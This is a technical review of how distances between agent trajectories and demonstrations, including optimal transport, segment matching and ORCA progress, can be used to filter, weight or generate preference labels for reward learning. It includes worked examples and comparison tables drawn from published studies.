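When the states are camera images, a network usually turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Whatever the embedding leaves out can't affect the distance. Fu and colleagues used a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. In a task where the arm puts a brown block into a hole, the block was nearly the same colour as the table, and the embedding seems to have left it out. The agent copied the arm's movements without picking up the block. A person comparing clips from this task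 would probably notice that the block wasn't picked up, but a filter based on this embedding could throw out their correct label.

An alternative is to train an embedding specifically for this comparison. Papagiannis and Li train theirs to push the agent's states away from the expert's, which makes the remaining differences easier to detect. Wang and colleagues compare videos of people with recordings of robots by training a network to give similar embeddings to the same stage of a task. Embeddings can also be learned from human feedback. If the agent's and demonstrator's bodies are too different for their states to be compared directly, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead compares the distances between states in one trajectory with those in the other.

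### From distances to rewards

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, turned transport into a simple recipe for recorded data, which they call Optimal Transport Reward labelling. Earlier methods had computed transport rewards while the agent was practising. Luo and colleagues take a fixed set of trajectories without rewards, solve the transport problem between each trajectory and a demonstration, and give every step a reward equal to minus its share of the cost:

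r_i = −(sum over j of p_ij × c_ij)

A trajectory's rewards sum to the negative of its transport cost, so ranking trajectories by total reward also ranks them by distance. With several demonstrations, the method keeps the rewards from the one that gives the highest total, so distance is again measured to the nearest demonstration. Any offline learning algorithm can then use the labelled data. Labelling a million steps took about a minute.

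Before training, the method also passes each reward through an exponential function to put it in a convenient range. This keeps the ranking of individual steps by reward but can change the ranking of whole trajectories. If two trajectories have the same transport cost, the one whose cost is concentrated in a few steps gets a higher total reward afterwards. A filter should therefore use the costs from before the exponential is applied.

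Luo and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using the best episode in each dataset as the demonstration. Across nine locomotion datasets, the agents' scores totaled 686 with one demonstration and 694 with ten, compared with 692 for agents trained on the true reward. Results on maze and robot-hand tasks were also close to those with the true reward.

These scores are limited evidence of how well the distance ranks trajectories. Copying the best tenth of the episodes, without any transport, scored 666, so a rough idea of which episodes are good may be enough to score well. Zhou and Biyik's finding that reward models of different accuracy led to similar offline policies supports this. Luo and colleagues plot the transport rewards against the true returns for one hopping robot and report a strong correlation, but they don't say how often the distance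 puts two trajectories in the right order.

### Is transport needed at all?

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares plain and temporal transport with two much simpler distances. The nearest-state distance compares each step of the trajectory with the closest demonstration state, wherever that state occurs in the demonstration. Segment matching divides the demonstration into as many consecutive pieces as the trajectory has steps, then compares each step only with the states in its own piece. If the trajectory and demonstration have the same length, this compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on.

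The distances for the three trajectories on the line are below. Time warping sums the distance along the path, and the other measures average it per step.

| Distance | A (0, 1, 1) | B (0, 0, 0) | C (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Temporal transport, mask of one step | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Dynamic time warping | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearest state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Segment matching | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

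The nearest-state distance can't distinguish between any of the three trajectories, because every position they visit occurs somewhere in the demonstration. Segment matching gives the same results as temporal transport without solving a transport problem.

The study covered 23 offline datasets from D4RL and nine Meta-World tasks in which the agent gathered its own data. The offline agents had one demonstration and the Meta-World agents had two. IQL and ReBRAC are offline learning algorithms, and the researchers tuned ReBRAC separately for each distance. The offline figures are total scores, and the last column is the average success rate.

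| Distance | Locomotion, IQL | Locomotion, ReBRAC | Mazes, IQL | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | 662 | 752 | 385 | 44% |
| Temporal transport | 695 | 759 | 383 | 50% |
| Nearest state | 679 | 758 | 404 | 0% |
| Segment matching | 709 | 759 | 384 | 46% |
| True reward | 709 | 796 | 390 | 21% |

In the offline tests, transport had no clear advantage. With ReBRAC, the four distances were within seven points of each other over nine datasets, and the nearest-state distance did best in the mazes. In Meta-World, the nearest-state distance failed on every task, while segment matching beat plain transport on all nine, but usually by only a point or two. Smoothing the segment-matching rewards over time raised that method's average to 49%. The true reward did poorly in Meta-World because it is given only for success.

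Dong and colleagues conclude that a distance has to respect the order of events when the agent gathers its own data. Order doesn't fully explain the results, because plain transport also ignores it and still reached 44%. In the line example, plain transport penalizes B for the demonstration states it never reaches, but the nearest-state distance gives B a perfect score for staying at the start. An agent rewarded that way has no reason to move. Covering the whole demonstration may therefore matter more than matching its order. The problem probably doesn't show up in offline data because the recorded robots were mostly moving already.

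Temporal order seems to matter more as demonstrations are added. When Dong and colleagues went from 1 to 20 demonstrations in the offline tests, using the nearest rule, scores declined for plain transport and the nearest-state distance but held up for temporal transport and segment matching. With more demonstrations, a state is more likely to lie close to some demonstration at the wrong stage of the task. Luo and colleagues had seen a slight improvement from 1 to 10 demonstrations, but only on locomotion. Labelling also takes longer with more demonstrations. With 20, labelling one maze dataset by transport took 48 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for training the agent.

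The results above use cosine costs, and the choice of cost made as much difference as the choice of distance. When Dong and colleagues repeated the IQL tests with straight-line (Euclidean) costs, seven of the twelve totals rose and five fell on the tasks that both versions cover. These totals don't support their report that performance generally declined. In locomotion, plain transport went from last of the four distances to first, with 698, and temporal transport fell to last, with 660. On the three locomotion datasets that mix good and bad attempts, the nearest-state distance led plain transport by 200 to 161 with cosine costs, but both scored 189 with Euclidean costs. It therefore makes sense to try more than one cost on pairs whose order is already certain. Segment matching is a sensible first distance to try if the trajectories are complete attempts at about the demonstrator's speed.

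## How does a distance decide which comparisons to keep?

Once both trajectories in a pair have a demonstration distance, a filter only needs to subtract one from the other. If D is the demonstration distance, the *distance gap* for a labelled pair is

gap = D(rejected trajectory) − D(preferred trajectory)

The gap is positive when the person preferred the trajectory closer to the demonstrations, and negative when they preferred the one farther away. The rules below use the gap to decide whether to keep a label. Whoever trains the reward model has to choose the threshold m, which is a positive number.

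```
agreement filter:  keep the label if gap > 0
margin filter:     keep the label if |gap| > m
combined filter:   keep the label if gap > m
veto filter:       keep the label if gap > -m
```

The *agreement filter* keeps a label only if ranking the two trajectories by distance gives the same order as the person's preference. The *margin filter* keeps a label only if the gap between the two distances is large enough, regardless of which trajectory the person preferred. The *combined filter* applies both conditions. The *veto filter* is more lenient and drops a label only when the distance order is the reverse of the person's and the gap is at least m.

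In the example of the gripper on a line, plain transport gave a distance of 1/3 for the gripper that stopped short and 1 for the gripper that never moved. Suppose a person mistakenly prefers the one that never moved. The gap is then −2/3. With m = 1/2, the margin filter keeps this label because the size of the gap, 2/3, is more than 1/2, while every other rule drops it. A margin filter therefore can't remove a wrong label on a pair with a large gap, and it improves accuracy only if people make fewer errors on such pairs.

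### Published parts of the filter

No published system seems to filter human preference labels by distance to demonstrations. The rules above combine parts that researchers have used separately. For example, *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) uses the ordering rule to label whichever simulated traffic scene is closer to a recorded one as preferred, with no human labels to check.

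The published method closest to the agreement filter checks labels against a score instead of a distance. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) set out to learn a reward for capture-the-flag between teams of small robot boats. They trained a policy to copy 50 games controlled by people, then had it play simulated games with 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of its choices made at random. In each pair of games, they labeled the less random one "preferred".

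Such labels are sometimes wrong, because a mostly random player can get lucky. Crowley and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the preferred game had at least as good a result and at least as high a score. The score was the team's own captures minus the opponents'. The learned reward followed the true score more closely than D-REX's did, an earlier method that also ranks trajectories by randomness. An agent's reward over a game also looked less noisy with the check, but this evidence is a plot of a single game. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the check removed.

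This check needs a known score or success criterion, and when one is available there is little need for a demonstration distance. It also suits whole games better than short segments, since the final score may have little to do with what happened in a particular segment. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) also keeps only the pairs on which two judgments agree. Three language models score each trajectory, and the scores determine which of two trajectories is better. A separate model then compares the two directly.

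The nearest published example of the margin filter is in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* by Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026). They measure how far each segment advances through a demonstrated task and drop pairs in which the difference is small. But the same measure also supplies the labels, so they are not filtering human judgements.

Other work uses demonstrations, transport or distance in different ways. Huang and colleagues use demonstrations to train the agent's initial policy, but have three reward models select clean labels for one another. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses transport to spread labels from labelled pairs to unlabelled ones, including on the drawer task. *Robobarista* (2016) filtered by distance, but it removed bad crowdsourced robot trajectories,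 whereas the filter discussed here removes bad comparisons between trajectories. It picked the trajectory with the smallest average distance to the others, assuming that at least half of the crowd had made a reasonable attempt, and used thresholds set by an expert to decide which trajectories were similar to it.

### How accurate are the labels that remain?

Nobody has tested this exact rule on human labels, so its effect has to be calculated. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, people get it wrong with probability e, and the distance misorders the pair with probability d. Suppose also that the two errors are independent, so the distance is no more likely to fail on pairs that people get wrong.

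With two possible answers, a label survives the agreement filter in two cases. Either the person and the distance are both right, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − d), or they are both wrong, which has probability ed. The *retention rate* is the sum of the two, and the *retained accuracy* is the correct part divided by that sum:

retained accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − d) / [(1 − e)(1 − d) + ed]

With e = 0.3 and d = 0.2, a set of 1,000 labels divides as follows.

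| | Distance right | Distance wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 560 kept | 140 discarded |
| Person wrong | 240 discarded | 60 kept |

The filter keeps 620 labels (62%), of which 560 (90%) are correct. Of the 380 labels it discards, 140 (37%) are correct. The filter raises accuracy from 70% to 90% by discarding four fifths of the wrong labels, but it also discards a fifth of the correct ones.

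A human label has odds of 7 to 3 of being correct, and the distance has odds of 4 to 1. When they agree, the odds that the label is correct are the product, 28 to 3. The filter therefore improves accuracy whenever the distance's error rate, d, is below one half. If the distance is no better than a coin flip, the filter discards half of the labels and leaves the rest as noisy as before.

It is fairer to compare the agreement filter with labelling every pair by distance alone, which in this example would give 1,000 labels, 80% of them correct. The filter gives fewer labels, but they are more accurate as long as people are right more than half the time. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, up to 60% of the pen-turning labels contradicted the benchmark reward. If all of those contradictions were errors and d were still 0.2, the filter would keep 44% of the labels, and only 73%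 of those would be correct, compared with 80% for distance alone. If the labellers were instead judging by a different standard from the reward, e would be lower than 60%, and the distance might be less reliable than the labellers.

Filtering looks less attractive when people label carefully. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari annotators mislabeled at most 10% of pairs. With a human error rate of e = 0.1 and a distance error rate of d = 0.2, filtering raises the accuracy of the retained labels from 90% to 97%, but 69% of the discarded labels were correct. Whenever the distance is wrong more often than people are, most of the labels the agreement filter discards are correct.

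### Shared errors

People and distances will sometimes be wrong about the same pairs. For example, if one gripper closes on the drawer handle and another closes just short of it, the difference may be small both on screen and in the features. If the person and the distance are both wrong on a share s of all pairs, the agreement filter keeps a share 1 − e − d + 2s of all labels. Labels that are both kept and correct make up a share 1 − e − d + s of all labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, s = ed, which is 6% in the example.

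Suppose now that the human label and the distance are both wrong on 15% of pairs, while their overall error rates stay at 30% and 20%. The filter keeps 80% of the labels, and 81% of those are correct. It catches only half of the human errors, compared with four fifths when the errors are independent. The retention rate is higher because the errors overlap. If the errors were independent, and people erred on 10% of pairs and the distance on 12.5%, the filter would also keep 80% of the labels, but 98% of them would be correct. The retention rate alone therefore can't show how accurate the remaining labels are.

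Even without a common cause, the errors of people and the distance are correlated if some pairs are harder for both. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, and the distance is wrong on 5% and 35%. If half of the pairs are hard, the overall error rates are again 30% and 20%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the labels the filter keeps are 87% accurate, rather than the 90% expected if errors were independent across the whole set. On hard pairs, the kept labels are only 65% accurate. The filter also raises the share of easy pairs from 50% to 63%.

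Some evidence suggests that errors linked to features are hard to detect. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) created label noise that depends on features of the behaviour and tested several learning algorithms on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Existing methods for removing noise had trouble detecting it. The study did not examine distance to demonstrations, which could do better if it used features that the annotators had overlooked. But if the distance depends on the same features that misled the annotators, the estimate of 90% is too optimistic.

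### Setting the threshold

The threshold has the same units as the distance, so a value that works for positions in centimetres can't be reused for image embeddings. It is usually more practical to sort the pairs by gap and drop a chosen share of them, starting with the smallest gaps.

This makes sense if the distance is more reliable when the gap is large. Suppose it gets the order wrong on 35% of 400 pairs with small gaps, 15% of 300 pairs with medium gaps and 5% of 300 pairs with large gaps, which is still 20% overall. If people err independently on 30% of the pairs in each group, the rules have the following effects.

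| Rule | Labels kept | Of these, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Agreement | 620 | 560 | 90% |
| Margin, medium and large gaps only | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Combined, medium and large gaps only | 396 | 378 | 95% |
| Combined, large gaps only | 204 | about 200 | 98% |
| Veto on medium and large gaps | 796 | 658 | 83% |

Raising the threshold of the combined filter makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The margin filter discards 400 labels here without improving accuracy, because people make errors at the same rate in every group. It would help if errors were more common on small-gap pairs. For example, if people erred on 45% of those pairs and 20% of the others, the margin filter would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. The human experiments leave it unclear how strongly errors cluster on small-gap pairs, so using a margin filter alone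 risks discarding labels without improving accuracy.

Luu and colleagues measured this trade-off for labels that come from the demonstrations themselves. Their progress score, based on ORCA, runs from 0 to 1, and a segment's value is how much the score rises during it. A higher threshold made the labels match the true reward more often but left fewer pairs. The trained robot policy's success rate peaked at a threshold of 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.95, even though almost all the remaining labels were correct. At 0.95, a pair is kept only if the score rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in one segment and hardly changes in the other. Their main experiments used the highest of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 that left enough pairs.

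So label accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise. These results also don't transfer directly to human labels. A larger gap makes the labels in Luu and colleagues' system more reliable, but in a filter for human labels it only makes the check on each label more reliable.

Another approach is to fix the share of labels to keep. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that score a chatbot's answers. The method matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions, and a match gets a high penalty if the texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction differ. Partial transport then matches only a set share of the labels and leaves out those with the highest penalties. The best share was roughly 1 minus the noise rate, so it fell as the researchers flipped more labels.

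Their results also show the effects of matching and discarding separately. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, the mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.072 with matching that had to use every label, and 0.057 with matching that could discard some. On HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, the corresponding errors were 0.083, 0.067 and 0.063, so discarding reduced the error much less there.

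If that rule carried over to demonstration distances, a noise rate of 30% would mean keeping 700 of the 1,000 labels. Ranking the labels by gap would keep all 620 that match the distance ordering, plus the 80 that contradict it by the least, just as a veto filter with a small threshold would. In the example with three groups, about 86% of those 700 labels would be correct, assuming the 80 are typical of contradicted labels with small gaps.

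However, the noise rate is usually unknown. Pan and colleagues estimated it for several preference datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, and got figures from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% for SHP. Such estimates can't easily distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, so a filter with a quota based on them could discard many sincere judgements.

### Large gaps and dissimilar trajectories

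A large gap also guarantees that the two trajectories differ from each other, provided that the distance obeys the *triangle inequality*, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If δ is such a distance, A and B are trajectories and E is a demonstration, then

δ(A, E) ≤ δ(A, B) + δ(B, E)

Subtracting δ(B, E) from both sides gives δ(A, E) − δ(B, E) ≤ δ(A, B). The same argument with A and B swapped covers the opposite case, so

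|δ(A, E) − δ(B, E)| ≤ δ(A, B)

The left side is the size of the distance gap. Two trajectories with a gap of 5 must therefore be at least 5 apart.

The bound also holds for several demonstrations if the demonstration distance is the distance to the nearest one. If E is the demonstration nearest to B, then A's demonstration distance is at most δ(A, E), which is at most δ(A, B) plus B's demonstration distance. Averaging the distances or pooling the demonstrations also preserves the bound.

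Two trajectories can have a small gap between their distances to the demonstrations and still differ from each other. If the demonstration visits positions 0, 1 and 2, a trajectory that visits 1, 2 and 3 and another that visits −1, 0 and 1 are each at a distance of 1 from it. The gap is zero, but the two trajectories are 2 apart. On the drawer task, one arm might miss the handle on the left and another on the right. Their trajectories would look quite different but could be equally far from the demonstrations.

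A margin filter therefore removes every pair whose trajectories are less than m apart. A viewer could hardly tell many of these pairs apart, but others are easy to distinguish, so the filter is a poor substitute for a direct measure of similarity. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for choosing which robot behaviours to compare, separates preference from distinguishability in its simulated labels. It labels the trajectory with the smaller feature error as preferred, and counts the pair as distinguishable only if a separate measure of discriminability exceeds a threshold.

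Exact transport satisfies the triangle inequality if it compares states by the straight-line distance between their features. If it uses squared distances, only the square root of the total satisfies the inequality. Segment matching with straight-line distances also satisfies it if all the trajectories are equally long. Many measures that researchers use in practice do not.

Cosine costs are one exception. Suppose a demonstration, trajectory B and trajectory A each stay in a single state, with feature vectors that point at 0°, 45° and 90° respectively. The cosine distance from the demonstration is 0.29 for B and 1 for A, a gap of 0.71, but A and B are 0.29 apart. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 and then using straight-line distances avoids this.

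The Sinkhorn approximation of the transport cost can also break the inequality. Suppose the demonstration visits positions 0 and 1, B visits 0.4 and 1.4, and A visits 0.8 and 1.8. Under exact transport, B is 0.4 from the demonstration, A is 0.8 from it, and A and B are 0.4 apart, so the bound holds with equality. With ε = 0.1, the difference between their distances to the demonstration is 0.42, but A and B are only 0.40 apart. The violation is small here because ε is small.

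Luo and colleagues point out that the Wasserstein distance (the exact transport distance) is a metric and so obeys the triangle inequality. But their experiments use cosine costs and the Sinkhorn approximation, so the inequality isn't guaranteed to hold for the distances they computed. A filter built on such distances may still work, but a large gap between two trajectories' distances to the demonstrations no longer proves that the trajectories are at least that far apart.

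### Weighting, flipping or asking again

A rule that either keeps or discards each comparison treats a slight contradiction the same as a strong one. The example with three groups shows how much this can matter. The table gives the probability that a human label is correct.

| Size of gap | Person and distance agree | Person and distance disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81% | 56% |
| Medium | 93% | 29% |
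| Large | 98% | 11% |

When the gap is small, a human label is more likely right than wrong even if the distance contradicts it. The agreement filter discards all of these labels, while the veto filter can keep them.

Another option is to use the probabilities in training. If a label has probability q of being correct and the reward model predicts the person's choice with probability P, the loss becomes

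−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

A label with q = 98% has nearly its usual effect, while one with q = 29% makes the model mildly favour the other trajectory. A label with q = 50% pulls the two total rewards together as if the pair were tied, whereas a discarded label has no effect. If q is uncertain because nobody knows how reliable the distance is, multiplying the ordinary loss by a small weight is safer.

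*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses weights to combine a few demonstrations with many human comparisons. It weights each step in a segment by its similarity to expert steps, which changes how much credit each step gets for a person's choice but not the choice itself. This makes it useful when a label is correct but doesn't show which steps mattered, and less suited to correcting a mistaken label.

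*Flipping* a label replaces the person's answer with the opposite one. If a filter flips every label that the distance contradicts, every pair ends up in the distance's order, and the human labels have no influence. In the example, that order is right 80% of the time, below the 90% from the agreement filter. Flipping only when the gap is large works better in theory, because about nine in ten of the flipped labels would be correct. But flipping a correct label does more damage than discarding it, because the reward model then trains on the opposite of what the person wanted.

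*CleanRM* (2026) makes a softer correction for language models. It uses optimal transport to compare noisy labels with a small set of clean ones, estimates a separate error rate for each example, and adjusts the loss, in effect partly flipping the label back. The transport cost includes text similarity because the method could otherwise match labels to clean examples on unrelated subjects while still reproducing the right overall mix of preferences. A demonstration filter has no clean labels to compare with, so its estimates depend on the assumption that behavior closer to the demonstrations is better.

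A method can also flip all of a labeller's comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a level of trust for each labeller and reverses the answers of those with a negative level. In simulations, a stabilised version of the method succeeded in every run with three reliable labellers and one who tended to choose the worse trajectory, but failed in every run when those numbers were swapped. The comparisons alone could not show that the majority was reversed. Demonstrations could, because a useful distance would contradict the reversed labellers more often than the reliable one.

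Asking more people to label the same comparison takes more human time but lets them overrule the distance. In the original example, the agreement filter contradicts 380 labels. If a second person independently gives the same answer as the first, the probability that the answer is right rises from 37% to 58%. A third matching answer raises it to 76%. The gain is smaller if the same feature of a clip misleads everyone, as may have happened with the majority votes that Brown and colleagues collected on Atari games.

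In the example with three groups, 176 of the 380 contradicted labels have small gaps. These are natural candidates for a second question because the available evidence barely favours either answer. Some will be near-ties that no number of votes would settle, so the second question should allow a tie as an answer.

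## Which systems already order trajectories by distance?

An agreement filter is useful only if the distance usually ranks the better of two trajectories first. Nobody has measured how often it does so on human labels. The nearest evidence comes from six published systems that rank, label or weight behaviour by how close it is to demonstrations or to behaviour that people have already judged. A seventh system checks an automatic ranking against a score.

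### Traffic scenes ranked against recorded driving

Tian and Goel used transport distances to make simulated traffic more realistic. Their small neural network, trained on recorded driving, takes one second of traffic with up to 128 road users and generates the next eight seconds. For each recorded scene, they generated 64 continuations and ranked them by distance from what really happened. They then formed 16 pairs, each with one of the 16 closest continuations as preferred and one of the 16 farthest as rejected. Leaving out the middle 32 works much like a margin filter, because it avoids many pairs with small gaps in distance.

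The calculation solves a separate transport problem between each road user's simulated and recorded time steps, then adds up the resulting distances. Five features describe each time step: whether there is a collision (weight 10), the distance to the edge of the road (5), the clearance to other road users (2), the control effort (1) and the speed (1). Position isn't included, so a car that takes a different turning can still be close to the recording if it drives similarly.

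Training on these pairs raised the model's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739, while ranking by average position error lowered it to 0.714. The choice of features mattered as much. When the transport distance used only the collision feature, the score was 0.724. Using only progress gave 0.710 and using only comfort gave 0.705, both below the model's score before any training on pairs.

Tian and Goel also tried the simpler approach of treating the recording as better than everything the model generates, which resembles the automatic labels in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari study. The realism score hardly changed, at 0.720. In a separate experiment that may explain this, a classifier that learned to tell recordings from simulations was right 83% of the time but relied heavily on how smooth the motion was. It gave a smooth scene with cars stuck on the road an 88% chance of being preferred, and a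 jerky but more human-like scene 19%. Comparing two simulations avoids this problem because both come from the same source. A filter for human labels has the same advantage when both segments come from the agent.

The realism score is weak evidence that people would prefer the closer scenes. It measures how probable the recorded scene is given 32 of the model's simulations, and it uses the same behavioural features as the distance, so the two are related by construction. Tian and Goel asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulated scenes by realism, but they report only how long this took, not how often the people agreed with the distance. A pair with one road user took 0.7 seconds and a pair with 80 took 42 seconds, so labelling the whole dataset would have taken one person an estimated 633 days. They acknowledge that the distance's relationship with human preference is "not strictly monotonic".

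### Progress through the best-matching demonstration

A recording of the same scene is an unusually good reference. Demonstrations for a robot arm may start from a different position, run at a different speed or use a different strategy, so Progress-Guided Preference Generation (Luu et al.) measures progress instead of resemblance.

Their progress score comes from Huey and colleagues' ORCA, which first turns the distance between the agent's image at step t and the demonstration's image j into a number between 0 and 1. It then tracks how well the agent has covered images 1 to j in the right order:

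```
P(t, j) = exp(-λ × distance between image t and image j)
C(t, j) = the larger of C(t-1, j) and C(t, j-1) × P(t, j)
progress at step t = C(t, last image but one) × P(t, last image)
```

The constant λ sets how quickly a mismatch lowers the score. For the gripper on a line, with λ = 1 and a demonstration that visits 0, 1 and 2, the progress scores are as follows.

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
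|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (0, 1, 2) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1 |
| A, stops short (0, 1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B, never moves (0, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, runs backwards (2, 1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Plain transport gave C a distance of 0, but here C ends with no more progress than it had at the start. A segment's value is its rise in progress, so the last step of the exact copy is worth 0.63 and the last step of A is worth 0.

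This value measures improvement, which isn't always what people judge. A segment in which the drawer stays fully open scores 0, which is lower than the score for a segment in which the gripper first gets near the handle. A person could reasonably prefer the open drawer, but an agreement filter based on progress would discard that label. In one experiment, Luu and colleagues compared only segments whose starting progress values were within 0.05 of each other, which avoids most such cases.

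When there are several demonstrations, each segment keeps the highest of its scores. A trajectory can therefore follow one demonstrator's strategy at first and another's later without being scored lower for switching. On a task where the arm puts a square nut on a rod, the trained policy succeeded 72% of the time when segments kept the highest score and 53% when they used the average. On an easier task, lifting a cube, the success rates were 97% and 91%.

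The main experiments began with policies that succeeded about 40% of the time on five simulated manipulation tasks. Each policy made 500 attempts, and Luu and colleagues then trained it further on pairs of segments from those attempts and from demonstrations. They also tested other measures with the same procedure. The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks for two ways of calculating a segment's value: the sum of its step scores and the change over the segment.

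| Measure | Sum of step scores | Change over the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal transport | 42% | 58% |
| Dynamic time warping | 62% | 58% |
| ORCA | 47% | 75% |

The method of computing a segment's value mattered about as much as the choice of measure. Summing ORCA's step scores counts the same progress again at every later step, so it favours segments from late in a trajectory. A reasonable-looking measure could also do harm, as on the cube task, where labels from summed temporal transport cut the success rate from 44% to 21%.

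With one exception, policies trained on Luu and colleagues' labels did about as well as policies trained on labels from a detailed true reward, where one was available. But the ranking of the robot's own attempts explains only part of this result, since many pairs contained segments from demonstrations. When the demonstrations were used only as references, not in the pairs, success still rose from 39% to 51% on the nut task and from 43% to 65% on a can-moving task, but fell from 44% to 33% on the cube task.

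The results also depended on the network that turns images into features. On the nut task, one network gave 72%, another 53% and a third 43%, barely above the starting policy. A person labeling clips of that task would give the same labels whichever network computes the distances, so switching networks could greatly change the share of labels that a filter rejects, even though the labels stay the same.

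Luu and colleagues also tested the method on GR00T N1.7, a large general-purpose robot model, with five demonstrations and 20 attempts for each of ten household tasks. Average success rose from 51% to 72%, compared with 65% for a method that used success labels to copy only the successful attempts. The robot still almost always failed to put two moka pots on a stove, since none of the 20 attempts at that task had succeeded. The method assumes that progress is mostly steady, so it may be inaccurate on tasks where the robot has to back up before going on.

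### Demonstrations as weights for individual steps

Search-based preference weighting, the method in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looks up the nearest demonstration step for every step of a labelled segment. If d_t is the distance for step t, the step's weight is

w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / (sum of exp(−d_k/τ) over all steps k in the segment)

The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. With τ = 0.7, the value that worked best, three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 77%, 18% and 4%. The segment's total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a weighted sum, so a person's choice mainly affects the predicted reward of steps that resemble the demonstration.

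The weights in every segment add up to 1. If all three steps were 10 units farther away, their weights would be the same, so a segment gets no advantage from being closer overall. The method assumes that the steps near the demonstration determined the person's choice. This is weaker than assuming that closer segments are better.

The same study provides one of the few direct tests of the stronger assumption. It includes SEABO, an earlier method that rewards each step for being close to its nearest demonstration step and uses no preferences. The table compares four approaches on seven of the study's eight Meta-World tasks. Each approach uses one demonstration, and those that use preferences also get 100 labels. "Distance first" means training the reward model on SEABO's rewards and then on the labels.

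| Task | Distance only | Labels only | Distance first | Labels with weighted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-open | 2% | 92% | 62% | 99% |
| Lever-pull | 0% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Sweep | 54% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Sweep-into | 34% | 32% | 28% | 58% |
| Handle-pull | 12% | 30% | 24% | 53% |
| Dial-turn | 11% | 34% | 44% | 46% |
| Box-close | 0% | 2% | 0% | 47% |

Distance alone nearly always failed to open the drawer, although a policy that copied the same demonstration succeeded 72% of the time. The demonstration was therefore good enough, and the problem is probably the nearest-step distance, which can give a perfect score to an arm that stays at the start. Even with 100 labels, starting from the distance reward gave worse results than labels alone on six of the seven tasks. But the distance was of some use on the two sweeping tasks, and training an agent on it is a harsher test than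 using it to rank existing segments.

Step weights may make some wrong labels more harmful. Suppose a person mistakenly rejects the segment in which the arm grips the handle and pulls. The weights then concentrate the error on those steps. The study didn't add label errors to test this, but it did use 200 real human labels on two tasks. The weighted method reached 56% on box-close and 70% on sweep-into, while Preference Transformer, a more elaborate reward model with no demonstrations, reached 19% and 39%. There is no result for equal weights on the same human labels, so it isn't clear how much of this difference came from the weighting.

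### Spreading ten labels over thousands of pairs

A system can also use segments that people have already compared as the reference, instead of demonstrations. It then ranks new segments based on the labelled ones they resemble. Labels inferred this way are called *pseudo-labels*. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents VOTP, a method of this kind that needs only about ten human comparisons.

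VOTP uses transport to match whole segments, rather than the time steps of two trajectories as is usual. A network trained on everyday videos turns each clip into a list of numbers. The transport problem then matches the 20 segments from the ten labelled pairs with the two segments of an unlabelled pair, X and Y. X and Y must each receive half of the total weight, so the labelled segments are divided between them.

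Matching segments jointly, as transport does, matters when both new segments look good. Suppose the only feature of a segment is how far the drawer is open at the end, and in the only labelled pair, a person preferred 20 cm to 0 cm. New segment X ends at 18 cm and Y at 14 cm. Both are closer to 20 cm than to 0 cm, so looking up the nearest labelled segment for each doesn't distinguish them. Transport matches each new segment to a different labelled one and minimizes the total distance. Matching X with 20 cm and Y with 0 cm gives 2 + 14 = 16 cm, while the reverse gives 18 + 6 = 24 cm. The first total is smaller, so X is labelled as preferred to Y.

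With more labels, each labelled pair contributes to a score. If μ(a, b) is the weight that the plan moves between labelled segment a and new segment b, and a person preferred w to l, the contribution is

μ(w, X) × μ(l, Y) − μ(w, Y) × μ(l, X)

The first product is large when X matches the winner and Y the loser, and the second is large when X matches the loser and Y the winner. If the total is positive, VOTP labels X as preferred. It then rescales the totals to between −1 and 1 and drops pairs whose total is close to zero, which is a margin filter for pseudo-labels. The reference segments are only the ones that were compared, losers as well as winners, although the paper's plain-language summary describes the method as measuring similarity to successful expert demonstrations.

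The researchers checked the pseudo-labels against the true reward. The pseudo-labels were 97% correct on the drawer task, between 90% and 99% correct on five other tasks, and 67% correct on the remaining task, sweep-into, where the arm sweeps a puck into a hole. If people mislabeled 30% of pairs and an independent second opinion were as accurate as these pseudo-labels, an agreement filter would keep labels that are 99% correct on the drawer task and 83% correct on sweep-into.

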